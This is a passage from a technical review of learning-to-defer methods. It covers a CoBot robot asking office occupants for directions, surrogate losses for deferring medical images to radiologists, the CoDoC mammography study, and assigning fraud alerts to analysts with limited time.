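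A robot that asks nobody and relies on its own steering makes the right turn three times in four and earns an average of 5, more than either learning robot earned.

Learning might still be better in the long run. Over 10,000 runs, the robot using Rosenthal and colleagues' method fell about 17,200 behind the exploit-only robot. If it then stopped exploring and earned the full 5.577 per run, while the other stayed at 4.742, it would need about 20,000 more runs to catch up.

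Much of this loss was avoidable. When the robot explored, it chose both its questions and its turns at random, and a random turn loses 5 on average and teaches it nothing about the occupants. It could have explored by asking more often and then making its best guess, which would have lost at most 1 per question. The exploit-only robot also learned very slowly because it started with the assumption that nobody would reply, which gave it no reason to ask. Had it started by assuming that everyone replies, it would have asked from the first run and lowered its estimates when people didn't answer.

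It is unclear how much the robot explored. The printed algorithm has it act at random whenever a random number exceeds $1/t$, so exploration would become more common with every run. The inequality is presumably a misprint and should be reversed. However, the reported average of 3.021 fits neither version. The printed rule should give an average near −0.2, and the reversed rule should give one near 5, because it would produce only a few dozen random actions in 10,000 runs.

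### What silence reveals

The benchmark is small enough to solve by hand. The following calculation is separate from Rosenthal and colleagues' simulation and assumes that every answer is right and that the robot knows both occupants' availabilities. Here, Carla is the occupant who answers 70% of the time, and Dan is the one who answers 40% of the time. Carla seems the obvious choice for the robot to approach.

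| | Head for Carla | Head for Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Gets an answer and turns correctly | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Gets silence and guesses correctly | 22.5% | 45% |
| Gets silence and guesses wrongly | 15% | 7.5% |
| Average reward | 6.375 | 8.025 |

Heading for Dan's office is better, even though the robot gets fewer answers that way. The robot makes a wrong turn only if it has drifted to the other office and the occupant there doesn't answer. If it was heading for Dan's office, that occupant is Carla, who usually answers. The more available person is most useful where the robot's own guess would be wrong.

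The robot also learns from silence. If it heads for Dan and hears nothing, it can raise its probability of being at his door from 75% to 86%, because it would expect silence from Dan. If it heads for Carla and hears nothing, it should lower its probability of being at her door from 75% to 60%. The reward for Dan's route is 1.65 higher than for Carla's, with 1.5 of that coming from fewer wrong turns and 0.15 from fewer answers, each of which lowers the reward by 1. If silence also lowered the reward by 1, the reward would be 7.5 for Dan's route and 6 for Carla's.

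This makes it harder to accept that the exploit-only robot was unlucky to take the route with lower availability. The hand calculation also gives both routes a higher reward than the 5.577 reported for a robot that knows the true values. Rosenthal and colleagues do not state which availabilities and accuracies they used to compare rewards, and wrong answers from the occupants could explain the gap.

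### A longer way round

Rosenthal and colleagues also planned a route through a map of their own building, using availability data from their study of 78 offices. The map covered a northern section with 37 of them. In the model, an answered question had a reward of −1, and reaching a particular laboratory had a reward of 100. The best plan took a longer path instead of the shortest one, passing occupants who were more likely to be available.

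An invented example shows why. A robot that passes three offices whose occupants each answer 20% of the time has a 49% chance of finding help from at least one. If they each answer 60% of the time, the chance is 94%. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the longer route leads to more successful journeys, but they compared plans on a map and give no count of completed journeys for either route. The comparison used availabilities from the earlier study, so it did not test the learning algorithm either.

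Learning them from scratch in a real office would be slow. Even if the robot always knew whose door it was at, it would need about 80 requests to one person to estimate an availability of 70% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, or around 3,000 requests for 37 occupants.

### Who pays for an unanswered question

The model assigns no penalty to an unanswered request because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that it has not bothered anyone. That assumption is reasonable for an empty office, but it fails for someone who hears the robot, loses their train of thought and doesn't respond, much like the administrators in Fogarty and colleagues' recordings who were on the phone or had a visitor.

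They also assume that the robot knows in advance how much of a burden a question is to each person. CoBot's earlier trial casts doubt on this, because visitors reacted differently to similar numbers of questions. Rosenthal and colleagues had five visitors follow the robot to four meetings each, and it asked them all nearly the same number of questions. On a scale from −2 (too many) to 2 (too few), three visitors rated the number −1, one −2 and one 0. The visitor who gave −2 was the only one who would not use CoBot again.

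The group later changed how it penalised requests for help. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) models a robot looking for someone to press the lift buttons. The model separates the probability that a person is in the office from the probability that they are willing to help, and it penalises the robot for asking anyone who is present, even if they refuse.

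They based this on a survey of fifty people. The participants' predicted willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked them that week and how recently. This makes exploration difficult for any robot, since each question it asks to learn a person's availability may make that person less willing to help. People were also less willing to help again if they hadn't been needed. If they walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone who could have helped had turned up. The survey asked about imagined requests, so the answers may not match what people do when a robot is at the door.

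In the building, CoBot first waited at the lift until someone came. It completed 66 journeys between floors this way and waited a minute on average, although Rosenthal and Veloso had observed that people used the lift once every five to ten minutes, depending on the floor. The waits were short because people were following the robot around out of curiosity, so an estimate of availability learned in those weeks would have been much too high later on.

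Once the novelty had worn off, the researchers let CoBot look for help in the offices. They limited its wait at the lift to about as long as it would expect to take to fetch someone. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot spends at most about six, twice what it would have needed by leaving at once. CoBot now waited 190 seconds on average before it left. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes between lift users, but the 190 seconds do not include the search that followed. A fairer comparison comes from their simulations, in which the robot found help fastest by going straight to the offices. Waiting at the lift before searching halved the number of offices it visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one.

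### The wording of the question

The accuracy of a person's answers also depends on how the robot asks, but all these models treat expertise as a property of the person. The Carnegie Mellon group ran two experiments in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. In one, people helped a toy robot recognise the shapes of blocks, and in the other they told a full-sized robot where it was. The researchers varied whether the robot described its surroundings, gave its best guess, stated how uncertain it was, or asked which features had led the person to the answer. The same combination of these produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the one that specialists in human–robot interaction had predicted would be best.

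An expertise estimate learned with one wording may therefore be wrong for another. Better wording can also help more than choosing a better person. In the invoice example, if a clearer question raised Ben's expertise from 85% to 90%, the value of his answer would rise from 10 to 15. Including the robot's own guess in the question is risky, because a person who simply agrees with it adds no information, and the robot may count the agreement as confirmation.

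## Medical images: training a classifier to choose among experts

CoBot had to learn about its helpers one question at a time, but a hospital can start with an archive of past images, many with a confirmed diagnosis and the opinion of the radiologist who read them. Engineers can use these records to train a learning-to-defer system whose predictor is a classifier, a program that assigns each image to a category such as "cancer" or "no cancer".

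### The loss for the whole system

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the system with two functions. For an image $x$, the classifier $h(x)$ gives a diagnosis, and the rejector $r(x)$ is 0 if the system keeps the image and 1 if it defers. If $y$ is the true diagnosis and $m$ is the expert's, the expected loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf 1_{r(x)=0}\,\mathbf 1_{h(x)\neq y}\;+\;\mathbf 1_{r(x)=1}\,(\mathbf 1_{m\neq y}+c)\,\big].$$

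Each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the fee for the expert's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. When the system keeps the image, its loss comes from the classifier's mistakes, and when it defers, its loss comes from the fee and the expert's mistakes. If the loss from deferring were constant, this would be Chow's problem again.

The best system defers to the expert when $e(x)-p(x)$ is at least $c$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the most likely diagnosis for image $x$ and $e(x)$ is the probability that the expert is right about that image. The invoice agent made the same comparison between itself and Ana or Ben, but here both probabilities depend on the image.

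Neural networks cannot learn this rule directly from the loss. They learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts those numbers to lower it. But this loss only counts mistakes and fees, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no diagnosis or deferral. The loss therefore stays the same, and the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the numbers. *DeferredSeg*, a 2026 method that makes the choice separately for each pixel of a medical image, has the same problem.

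### A smooth substitute

Engineers therefore train the network on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that they can minimise in place of the original loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the original.

Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more category. The network produces a score for every diagnosis and one for deferral, and a standard function called the softmax makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to one. If $s_y$ is the score of the correct diagnosis and $s_\perp$ is the deferral score, the loss on one training image, leaving out the fee, is

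$$-\log s_y-\mathbf 1_{m=y}\log s_\perp .$$

The first term raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and the second raises the deferral score, but only on images the expert got right. Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives a score of $P(k\mid x)/(1+e(x))$ for each diagnosis $k$ and $e(x)/(1+e(x))$ for deferral. All the scores have the same denominator, so the best choice has the highest score.

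Suppose an image has an 80% probability of showing one diagnosis and a 20% probability of showing another. If the expert is right 90% of the time on such images, the scores for the two diagnoses and for deferring are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the system defers. If the expert is right only 70% of the time, the scores are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the system classifies the image itself. A more general version of the loss handles fees by giving cheaper choices more weight.

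Consistency guarantees less in practice than in theory, because real networks have limited capacity and data. Mozannar and Sontag also defined a guarantee for restricted models, which applies when some model of the chosen type could make no errors. An older loss satisfies this second guarantee but is not consistent, and in one of their image tests it produced a system that never deferred. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses how to satisfy both guarantees.

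### Why the classifier should give up some cases

Suppose a hospital has 100 chest X-rays, 60 of which show support devices such as tubes. The radiologist knows the histories of the patients with devices and reads 95% of their X-rays correctly, but only 60% of the other 40. A small classifier trained on all the images is right 80% of the time in both groups. The fee for asking the radiologist is 5% of the cost of an error.

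| System | Errors | Errors plus fees |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 20 | 20 |
| Radiologist alone | 19 | 24 |
| General classifier, deferring on images with devices | 11 | 14 |
| Specialised classifier, deferring on images with devices | 7 | 10 |

The classifier is equally confident in both groups, so a confidence threshold cannot separate them. With a 5% penalty for deferring and an expert assumed to be always right, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 95%. It would send every image to the radiologist, which gives the highest loss in the table. The third system compares the classifier with the radiologist and defers only where the radiologist is better, even though 80% confidence hardly suggests that an image is difficult.

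Since the radiologist will diagnose the images with devices, the classifier doesn't have to be good at them. A small model that isn't trained to fit them might get 90% of the remaining images right, while its accuracy on images with devices falls to 50%. This model, shown in the last row, would make 34 errors if it worked alone, but with the radiologist it forms the best system in the table.

Specialising also makes the system more dependent on the radiologist's availability. If no answer comes, the classifier has to diagnose images that its training gave little weight. In this example, the general classifier becomes the better choice once the radiologist answers fewer than about 78% of requests in time. The loss above does not account for late or missing answers.

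Mozannar and Sontag tested specialisation on artificial data with two groups, using models that could only draw a straight boundary. Over 200 trials, their method beat separately trained models of the classifier and the expert by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). It did so only when they trained the classifier to ignore the examples that the expert got right. When they gave those examples full weight, it did no better than the separate models.

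The advantage was smaller for larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it averaged about one percentage point. It grew to nearly eight points when the researchers cut the training set to 2,000 images (70.1% of answers right, against 62.3%). Part of that gain may have come from training one network instead of two, rather than from specialisation.

They then used CheXpert, which contains over 224,000 chest X-rays, to train systems to detect five conditions. Their simulated radiologist was more accurate on images that showed support devices. When its accuracy was 100% on those images and 70% on the rest, the new method raised the best achievable AUROC by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition. AUROC is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it. When the simulated radiologist was 70% accurate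 whether or not support devices were present, the gains were at most 0.010.

This was a favourable test because the expert's accuracy depended only on something visible in the image. The reference answers came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiology reports, so a correct diagnosis could be marked wrong if the report or the extraction contained an error.

Deferral rules with the same diagnostic performance can also make very different demands on people's time. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added the uncertainty of the model's predictions to the deferral decision. For fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without that information. Both versions scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that falls with missed cases and false alarms.

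### One score for each expert

With several radiologists, the system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) give each expert a separate deferral score. Training raises an expert's score on images that this expert diagnosed correctly. The system then picks the highest score among all the diagnoses and experts, and either gives that diagnosis or asks that expert. They proved that the training loss, an extension of the softmax loss, is consistent.

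Its estimates of expertise are less reliable, because all the scores have to add up to one. If two radiologists have a 90% and a 60% chance of being right about an image, their ideal scores are 0.9/2.5 = 0.36 and 0.6/2.5 = 0.24, which leaves 0.40 for the diagnoses. The system estimates each radiologist's expertise by dividing their score by the total left for the diagnoses, which for the first radiologist gives 0.36/0.40 = 90%.

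Now suppose that imperfect training raises the first score to 0.40 and leaves 0.36 for the diagnoses. The estimates become 111% for the first radiologist and 67% for the second. The first estimate is impossible, and the second has risen even though that radiologist's score has not changed.

This may not affect a system that only picks the largest score, because the conversion keeps the radiologists in the same order. It matters when the system subtracts a fee or multiplies by each person's availability, as the invoice agent did, because those calculations need actual probabilities.

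Verma and colleagues' alternative, called one-vs-all, separately estimates the probability that each expert will be right. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1, and the estimates don't have to add up to a fixed total. They compared the one-vs-all and softmax losses using 4 to 20 copies of a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time on five categories and guessed on the other five. The average gap between estimated and actual expertise was about 2% for one-vs-all and 4.5% for the softmax. In another test, one expert always guessed at random while three others improved. The softmax system's error in estimating the guesser's expertise rose almost in step with the others' skill.

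Better calibration did not always lead to better decisions. One-vs-all was more accurate with up to 12 copies of the expert, but the softmax was more accurate with 20. On photographs of skin lesions, Verma and colleagues added simulated experts one at a time, each more accurate than the last. The softmax system sometimes did worse than a classifier with no experts, while one-vs-all never did.

Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), report that existing consistent losses suppress rare specialists, get worse as the pool grows and fit the data poorly when experts duplicate one another. The softmax loss shows how this could happen. Every image contributes one unit of training weight for its correct diagnosis and another for each expert who was right. With one expert who is right 70% of the time, the diagnosis gets 59%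 of the weight on average. With 20 such experts it gets 7%, so training puts much less emphasis on learning to diagnose. Montreuil and colleagues propose estimating the diagnosis and the experts' performance separately. A large pool does not always favour separate estimates, however, as Verma and colleagues' result with 20 identical experts shows.

### Several opinions, and what to show each expert

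Verma and colleagues also let the system ask several experts at once and take a majority vote. They used conformal inference, a method that sets a cut-off from held-out cases, to choose a group that should include the best expert at least 90% of the time. The group's size varied from image to image. In a simulation where only one or two of ten experts knew the category, this method was about 90% accurate, while always asking the top five was less than 80% accurate. Once three experts knew the category, both approaches did equally well.

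The calculation assumes that extra opinions cost very little. Suppose that three radiologists are each right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, an error costs 100 and each opinion costs 5. A majority vote is right 93.9% of the time, which lowers the average cost of errors by 8.9 compared with one opinion, but the two extra opinions cost 10. Asking two radiologists, and the third only if they disagree, is better because it always gives the same answer as a full vote and the extra opinions cost only 6.3 on average. If the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, either arrangement gains less.

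Sometimes experts contribute different knowledge instead of repeated answers to the same question. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, gives the example of cancer treatment, which may need a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist together. His methods send a case to the top $k$ experts instead of just one. A majority vote would be a poor way to combine their judgments, because each specialist may be the only one who can judge part of the case.

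The system can also choose what information to give an expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, call this information "advice", though here it goes to the expert, not the agent. Their system picks the combination of expert and information source with the lowest total of expected error, the expert's fee and the price of the source.

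For example, one radiologist might be right 88% of the time without a patient's earlier scans and 90% with them, while another improves from 85% to 95%. Suppose an error costs 100, fetching the scans costs 3 and both radiologists charge the same fee. Excluding that fee, the expected cost for the first radiologist is 12 without the scans and 13 with them, and for the second it is 15 without and 8 with. The system should therefore fetch the scans and choose the second radiologist. If it chose a radiologist before considering the scans, it would pick the first, who is more accurate without them.

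Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural surrogate for this joint choice is inconsistent. It multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. In one of their examples, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one version of the surrogate scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 and 0.40, so it picks the second. The high cost of the first expert with advice worsens that expert's score, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

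The researchers' own method estimates how often each combination fails when a reference expert is right and when that expert is wrong. It had the lowest average loss in both main comparisons, though by small margins, such as 0.576 against 0.584 in one fact-checking test. The experts were language models and other classifiers, so the results don't show how a radiologist would use the extra information. The researchers also reported losses on the development data they had used to tune some settings, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

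### Few labels and unfamiliar readers

Verma and colleagues' training method needs every expert's answer to every training image, so 10 radiologists and 10,000 images would require 100,000 readings. Simple estimates of expertise also need many cases, as CoBot's estimates of availability did. Estimating 10 radiologists' accuracy on each of five kinds of case, with a margin of error of five percentage points, would take about 7,000 readings if each radiologist is right 90% of the time.

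Mozannar and Sontag reduced this burden by having the expert label only some of the images. They trained a model on those images to predict where the expert would err, then used its predictions for the rest. The surrogate helps here because it depends only on whether the expert was right, not on which wrong answer the expert gave.

The researchers tested this with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that had no expert answers and 5,000 that did. The answers came from real crowdworkers, but each was drawn at random from about fifty people's responses, so the "expert" represented the average crowdworker rather than any one person. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. The system with filled-in answers reached 96.3% and classified about half the images itself. Separately trained models of the classifier and the expert reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone.

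Filling in an expert's missing answer with a single prediction hides how uncertain that prediction is. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) handles missing answers with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between calculating their probabilities under the current model and retraining the model with those probabilities. The system can also limit each expert's workload. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose experts, without training a deferral rule.

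A remaining problem is that hospitals don't assign images at random. Suppose a senior radiologist is right about 95% of easy images and 70% of hard ones, but 80% of the images in her record are hard. Her recorded accuracy is 75%, although she would be right about 90% of the time on an ordinary mix with 20% hard images. A model can correct for this if it can recognise the hard images. But if colleagues sent them to her because of something in the patient's notes, a model given only the image will underestimate her accuracy.

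New radiologists pose the opposite problem because they have almost no record. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a system on many experts so that it can adapt to an unfamiliar one from a small set of example answers. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods struggled with experts who behaved differently from those in training. It instead uses a Bayesian model that starts from a prior guess about each expert, as Bhatt and colleagues' counts do. The abstract of its first version reports gains of 1–16% for experts seen in training and 4–28% for unseen ones.

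A prior guess counted as two answers in Ana's case, but it can count for far more. If radiologists at a hospital are usually right 85% of the time, the system might treat that as 20 earlier cases, 17 right and 3 wrong. A newcomer who gets three of the first five cases right then has an estimated expertise of 20/25, or 80%, instead of 60%. This protects good newcomers from a few unlucky cases, but it also means the system would take longer to stop sending work to poor ones.

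*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traces some of the remaining failures to how networks represent skill. If most training experts with a certain profile were good at one diagnosis, a network can learn a shortcut tied to that diagnosis. It may then misjudge a new expert who is equally skilled at a different one. The proposed design treats diagnoses interchangeably, so the network has to use the new expert's performance on the relevant diagnosis rather than that diagnosis's position in a list.

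### From simulated experts to mammograms

Most of this evidence comes from simulated experts. Mozannar and Sontag ran six sets of experiments, Verma and colleagues used four datasets, and Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues used two. None of these twelve tests measured deferral to an identifiable person, and only one used human answers, from crowdworkers, to simulate the expert. Simulated experts usually follow a simple pattern, such as being good at five categories and guessing at the rest. Real radiologists and classifiers may find the same images difficult, so there would be less to gain from passing cases between them.

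In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) used past decisions by real clinicians. Their system, CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, works with a diagnostic AI that the hospital cannot modify, which rules out the kind of specialisation described above. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the AI's diagnosis or defer to the usual clinical process.

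Training CoDoC requires the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC uses these to estimate how scores and decisions are distributed among patients with and without the disease. For each score, it then calculates how deferring to clinicians would change sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears).

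Suppose a narrow range of scores just below the AI's threshold for cancer contains 10% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women. If readers would recall 60% of those cancers and 10% of those healthy women, deferring these cases to them raises sensitivity by 6 points and lowers specificity by 0.5 points. In a group of 1,000 women with 16 cancers, that means about one more cancer found, five more false alarms and 51 more images for people to read. The designers choose the relative weights of sensitivity and specificity, and CoDoC defers where the weighted gain is positive. It smooths its estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the range. This smoothing helped most when the tuning set was small.

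The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months, so some of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the mammograms. In the UK, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the case.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
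| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the most convincing because it improves on double reading in both columns while reducing the average number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the rounded specificities in the table imply about 21%. They also estimate that recalls would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

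The other settings involve a trade-off. When set for sensitivity, CoDoC would find about one more cancer in every 2,000 women than double reading, but would also raise about 20 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because their test allowed a difference of up to five points. They also describe the version with one reader as more accurate than double reading, using only 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it would miss about one more cancer in every 2,000 women.

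CoDoC also did well with a different company's AI on American mammograms, where its specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists and 70.0% for the AI. Its sensitivity equalled the radiologists' 96.7%. But only 61 examinations had malignant tumours, and these were split evenly between the training and test sets, so the sensitivity comparison is based on about 30 cancers.

For tuberculosis, the researchers tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points but did not improve the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule would have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test data itself and let it choose up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it gained almost nothing. The radiologists may still have been right about some images that the AI got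 wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those images from the AI's confidence scores.

CoDoC treats the clinicians as a single source of answers and doesn't choose among them. It still improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British clinician whose decisions were not in its training data. This suggests that a model of the average clinician can be enough to decide when to defer, though choosing a particular clinician would require records for each one.

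### When readers know that the AI has passed

The clinicians in the CoDoC study had made their decisions years earlier, during ordinary screening. They didn't know that an AI would later defer some of the images to them, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The results therefore depend on the assumption that clinicians would judge a deferred image exactly as they did during screening.

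There are good reasons to doubt this. A reader can infer something about an image from the fact that the AI deferred it. Suppose 1.6% of the women screened have cancer, and the AI defers a third of the images, which include 80% of the cancers. The cancer rate among deferred images is then 3.8%. An ambiguous shadow that triples the odds of cancer would imply a probability of 4.7% in ordinary screening but 10.6% in a deferred image. A reader who knows about the selection should therefore be more willing to recall the patient. A reader might also overreact, assume that every deferred image contains something suspicious, or tire sooner because the AI has already handled the easy cases.

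Readers who see the AI's own diagnosis may simply agree with it, as people may with a robot's guess. To separate this effect from the effect of knowing that the AI deferred, researchers would have to give the same deferred images to comparable readers, tell only some of them about the deferral and show only some of them the AI's diagnosis. They cannot separate the two effects by replaying old decisions.

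The same limitation applies to studies of whether a person or software should examine an image first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several ways of finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and deferred to the physician if uncertain, and 82.4% when the physician went first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7% and the physician alone 80.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of deferral over the AI alone is uncertain. A physician who knew that the AI had found a case difficult might also have judged it differently.

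A prospective study, which follows patients as screening takes place, comes closer to testing how people respond. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes one in which an AI excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by almost as much. Readers who know that the remaining images carry a higher risk would be expected to recall more patients, but other changes in the screening process could have had the same effect. CoDoC's replay of old readings had predicted fewer recalls at about the same detection rate.

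## Fraud alerts: sharing cases among analysts with limited time

The methods for medical images choose the best expert for each image separately. If one radiologist is better than the classifier and all her colleagues on every image, these methods send her every image, regardless of her workload. Expert time is also limited at banks, where software screens applications for fraud and a small team of analysts has to review the alerts.

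Giving each case to the best available analyst can lower the total saving, even with only two cases. Suppose that, compared with letting the agent decide, Ana would save 10 on case 1 and 8 on case 2, while Ben would save 9 and 1. Each has time for one case. An agent that assigns the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, for a total saving of 11. If Ben takes case 1 and Ana takes case 2, the total is 17. Ana would save more than Ben on either case, but only 1 more on case 1 and 7 more on case 2, so it is better to give her case 2.

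### The price of an expert's next hour

With more cases and more people, the agent has to solve an assignment problem. Let $C_{ij}$ be the expected cost if decision-maker $j$ handles case $i$, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ gets that case and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases $j$ has time for. The agent should choose the $z_{ij}$ to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}z_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1 \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i z_{ij}\le H_j \text{ for every } j.$$

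The first constraint assigns every case to exactly one decision-maker, and the second keeps each decision-maker within their limit. The agent is also a decision-maker, usually with no limit.

The solution assigns each person's time a value $\lambda_j$, which economists call a shadow price. Apart from ties, the best assignment sends each case to the person with the lowest $C_{ij}+\lambda_j$. In the example, a value of 4 for Ana and 0 for Ben is enough. Ana's saving falls to 6 on case 1, less than Ben's 9, and to 4 on case 2, still more than Ben's 1, so Ben gets case 1 and Ana gets case 2. Any value between 1 and 7 for Ana gives the same result.

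This price is added to the cost of asking, because it covers what else the agent could have used that time for. It is zero when a person has time to spare. It also shows what more of that person's time would be worth. If Ana could take both cases, the total saving would rise only from 17 to 18, so a second hour of her time is worth 1, even though she would save 8 on the case she spent it on.

When cases arrive one at a time, the agent can use the value of an analyst's time to decide whether to keep that analyst free. Suppose Ana has one hour left and a case arrives on which she beats Ben by 1. The agent should give it to Ben if it expects a later case on which her advantage is larger.

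### Nine simulated fraud analysts

By 2024 some learning-to-defer methods could apply a fixed penalty for using each expert, which discourages overuse but cannot adapt to staffing that changes from day to day. Alves, Leitão and colleagues built a method that receives workload limits only when it assigns cases, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

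Alves and colleagues' method has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. A second model uses an application's details and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that the analyst will judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, within everyone's limits. The second model needs a decision from only one analyst on each past alert. The classifier was trained on all alerts, rather than allowed to specialise, in case analysts were absent.

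They tested the method on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and a decision-maker then approved or rejected each one. At the stricter of two settings, the alert model flagged about 5% of legitimate applications and caught 52% of the frauds, so nearly half the frauds never reached the review stage, which the method was meant to improve.

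The nine analysts were simulated, and each one's chance of error depended on a random selection of the application's features and on the alert model's score. Their average misclassification costs were spread around the classifier's. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted as much as turning down 17.5 legitimate customers. For every 100 flagged applications in that setting, the analysts wrongly turned down 25 and missed about two frauds. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduced a related fraud dataset with simulated analysts, warns that such analysts cannot replace real people and may exaggerate biases, because each feature pushes their error rate in only one direction.

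For training, the researchers sent four months of alerts to analysts at random, which gave about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. In the test, the nine analysts and the classifier each had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The table shows the cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Wrongful refusals equal to one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | Alves and colleagues |
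|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

One-vs-all is Verma and colleagues' method, which uses a separate model for each analyst. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% but don't say what they compared their method with. The rounded figures in the table imply savings of about 9% against one-vs-all and 13% against random assignment. Alves and colleagues' method had the lowest average cost in all six settings, but in the first setting it beat random assignment in only 56% of the test runs, so there was no clear difference between the two.

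### Where the savings came from

Alves and colleagues credit the improvement over one-vs-all to modelling the analysts together. But the two systems also assigned alerts differently. When an analyst had no time left, one-vs-all passed the alert to the next-best analyst, like the agent that served Ana and Ben in order, while the new method optimised assignments across the whole batch. This difference could explain why one-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six settings. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to run the solver on the one-vs-all estimates too.

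Better knowledge of the analysts cannot explain all of the savings. In the two settings where wrongful refusals cost least, both methods were worse than chance at ranking alerts by how likely an analyst was to judge them correctly. Yet in one of these settings the new method cut costs by 15%. Alves and colleagues suggest that a system can still gain in such settings by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

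The way the method handles costs may also have limited the savings. During training, a fraudulent application has a weight of 1 and a legitimate one 0.057, so the models estimate a cost-weighted probability of being right. This ranks the decision-makers correctly for any one alert, but the solver adds the probabilities across alerts as though every alert were equally important. Suppose Ana's advantage over Ben is ten points on an alert with a 2% chance of fraud and eight points on another with a 50% chance. If each can take one alert, the solver gives Ana the first, even though her advantage is worth about 0.008 there and 0.042 on the second. Multiplying each probability by the alert's average weight would correct this.

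Because the classifier and the analysts had fixed shares of the alerts, the experiment tested whom to ask but barely tested when to ask. A bank would normally let the classifier take as many alerts as it handled well. The solver allows this if the shares are treated as upper limits, but the reported savings do not measure the effect of doing so.

### Experts who change

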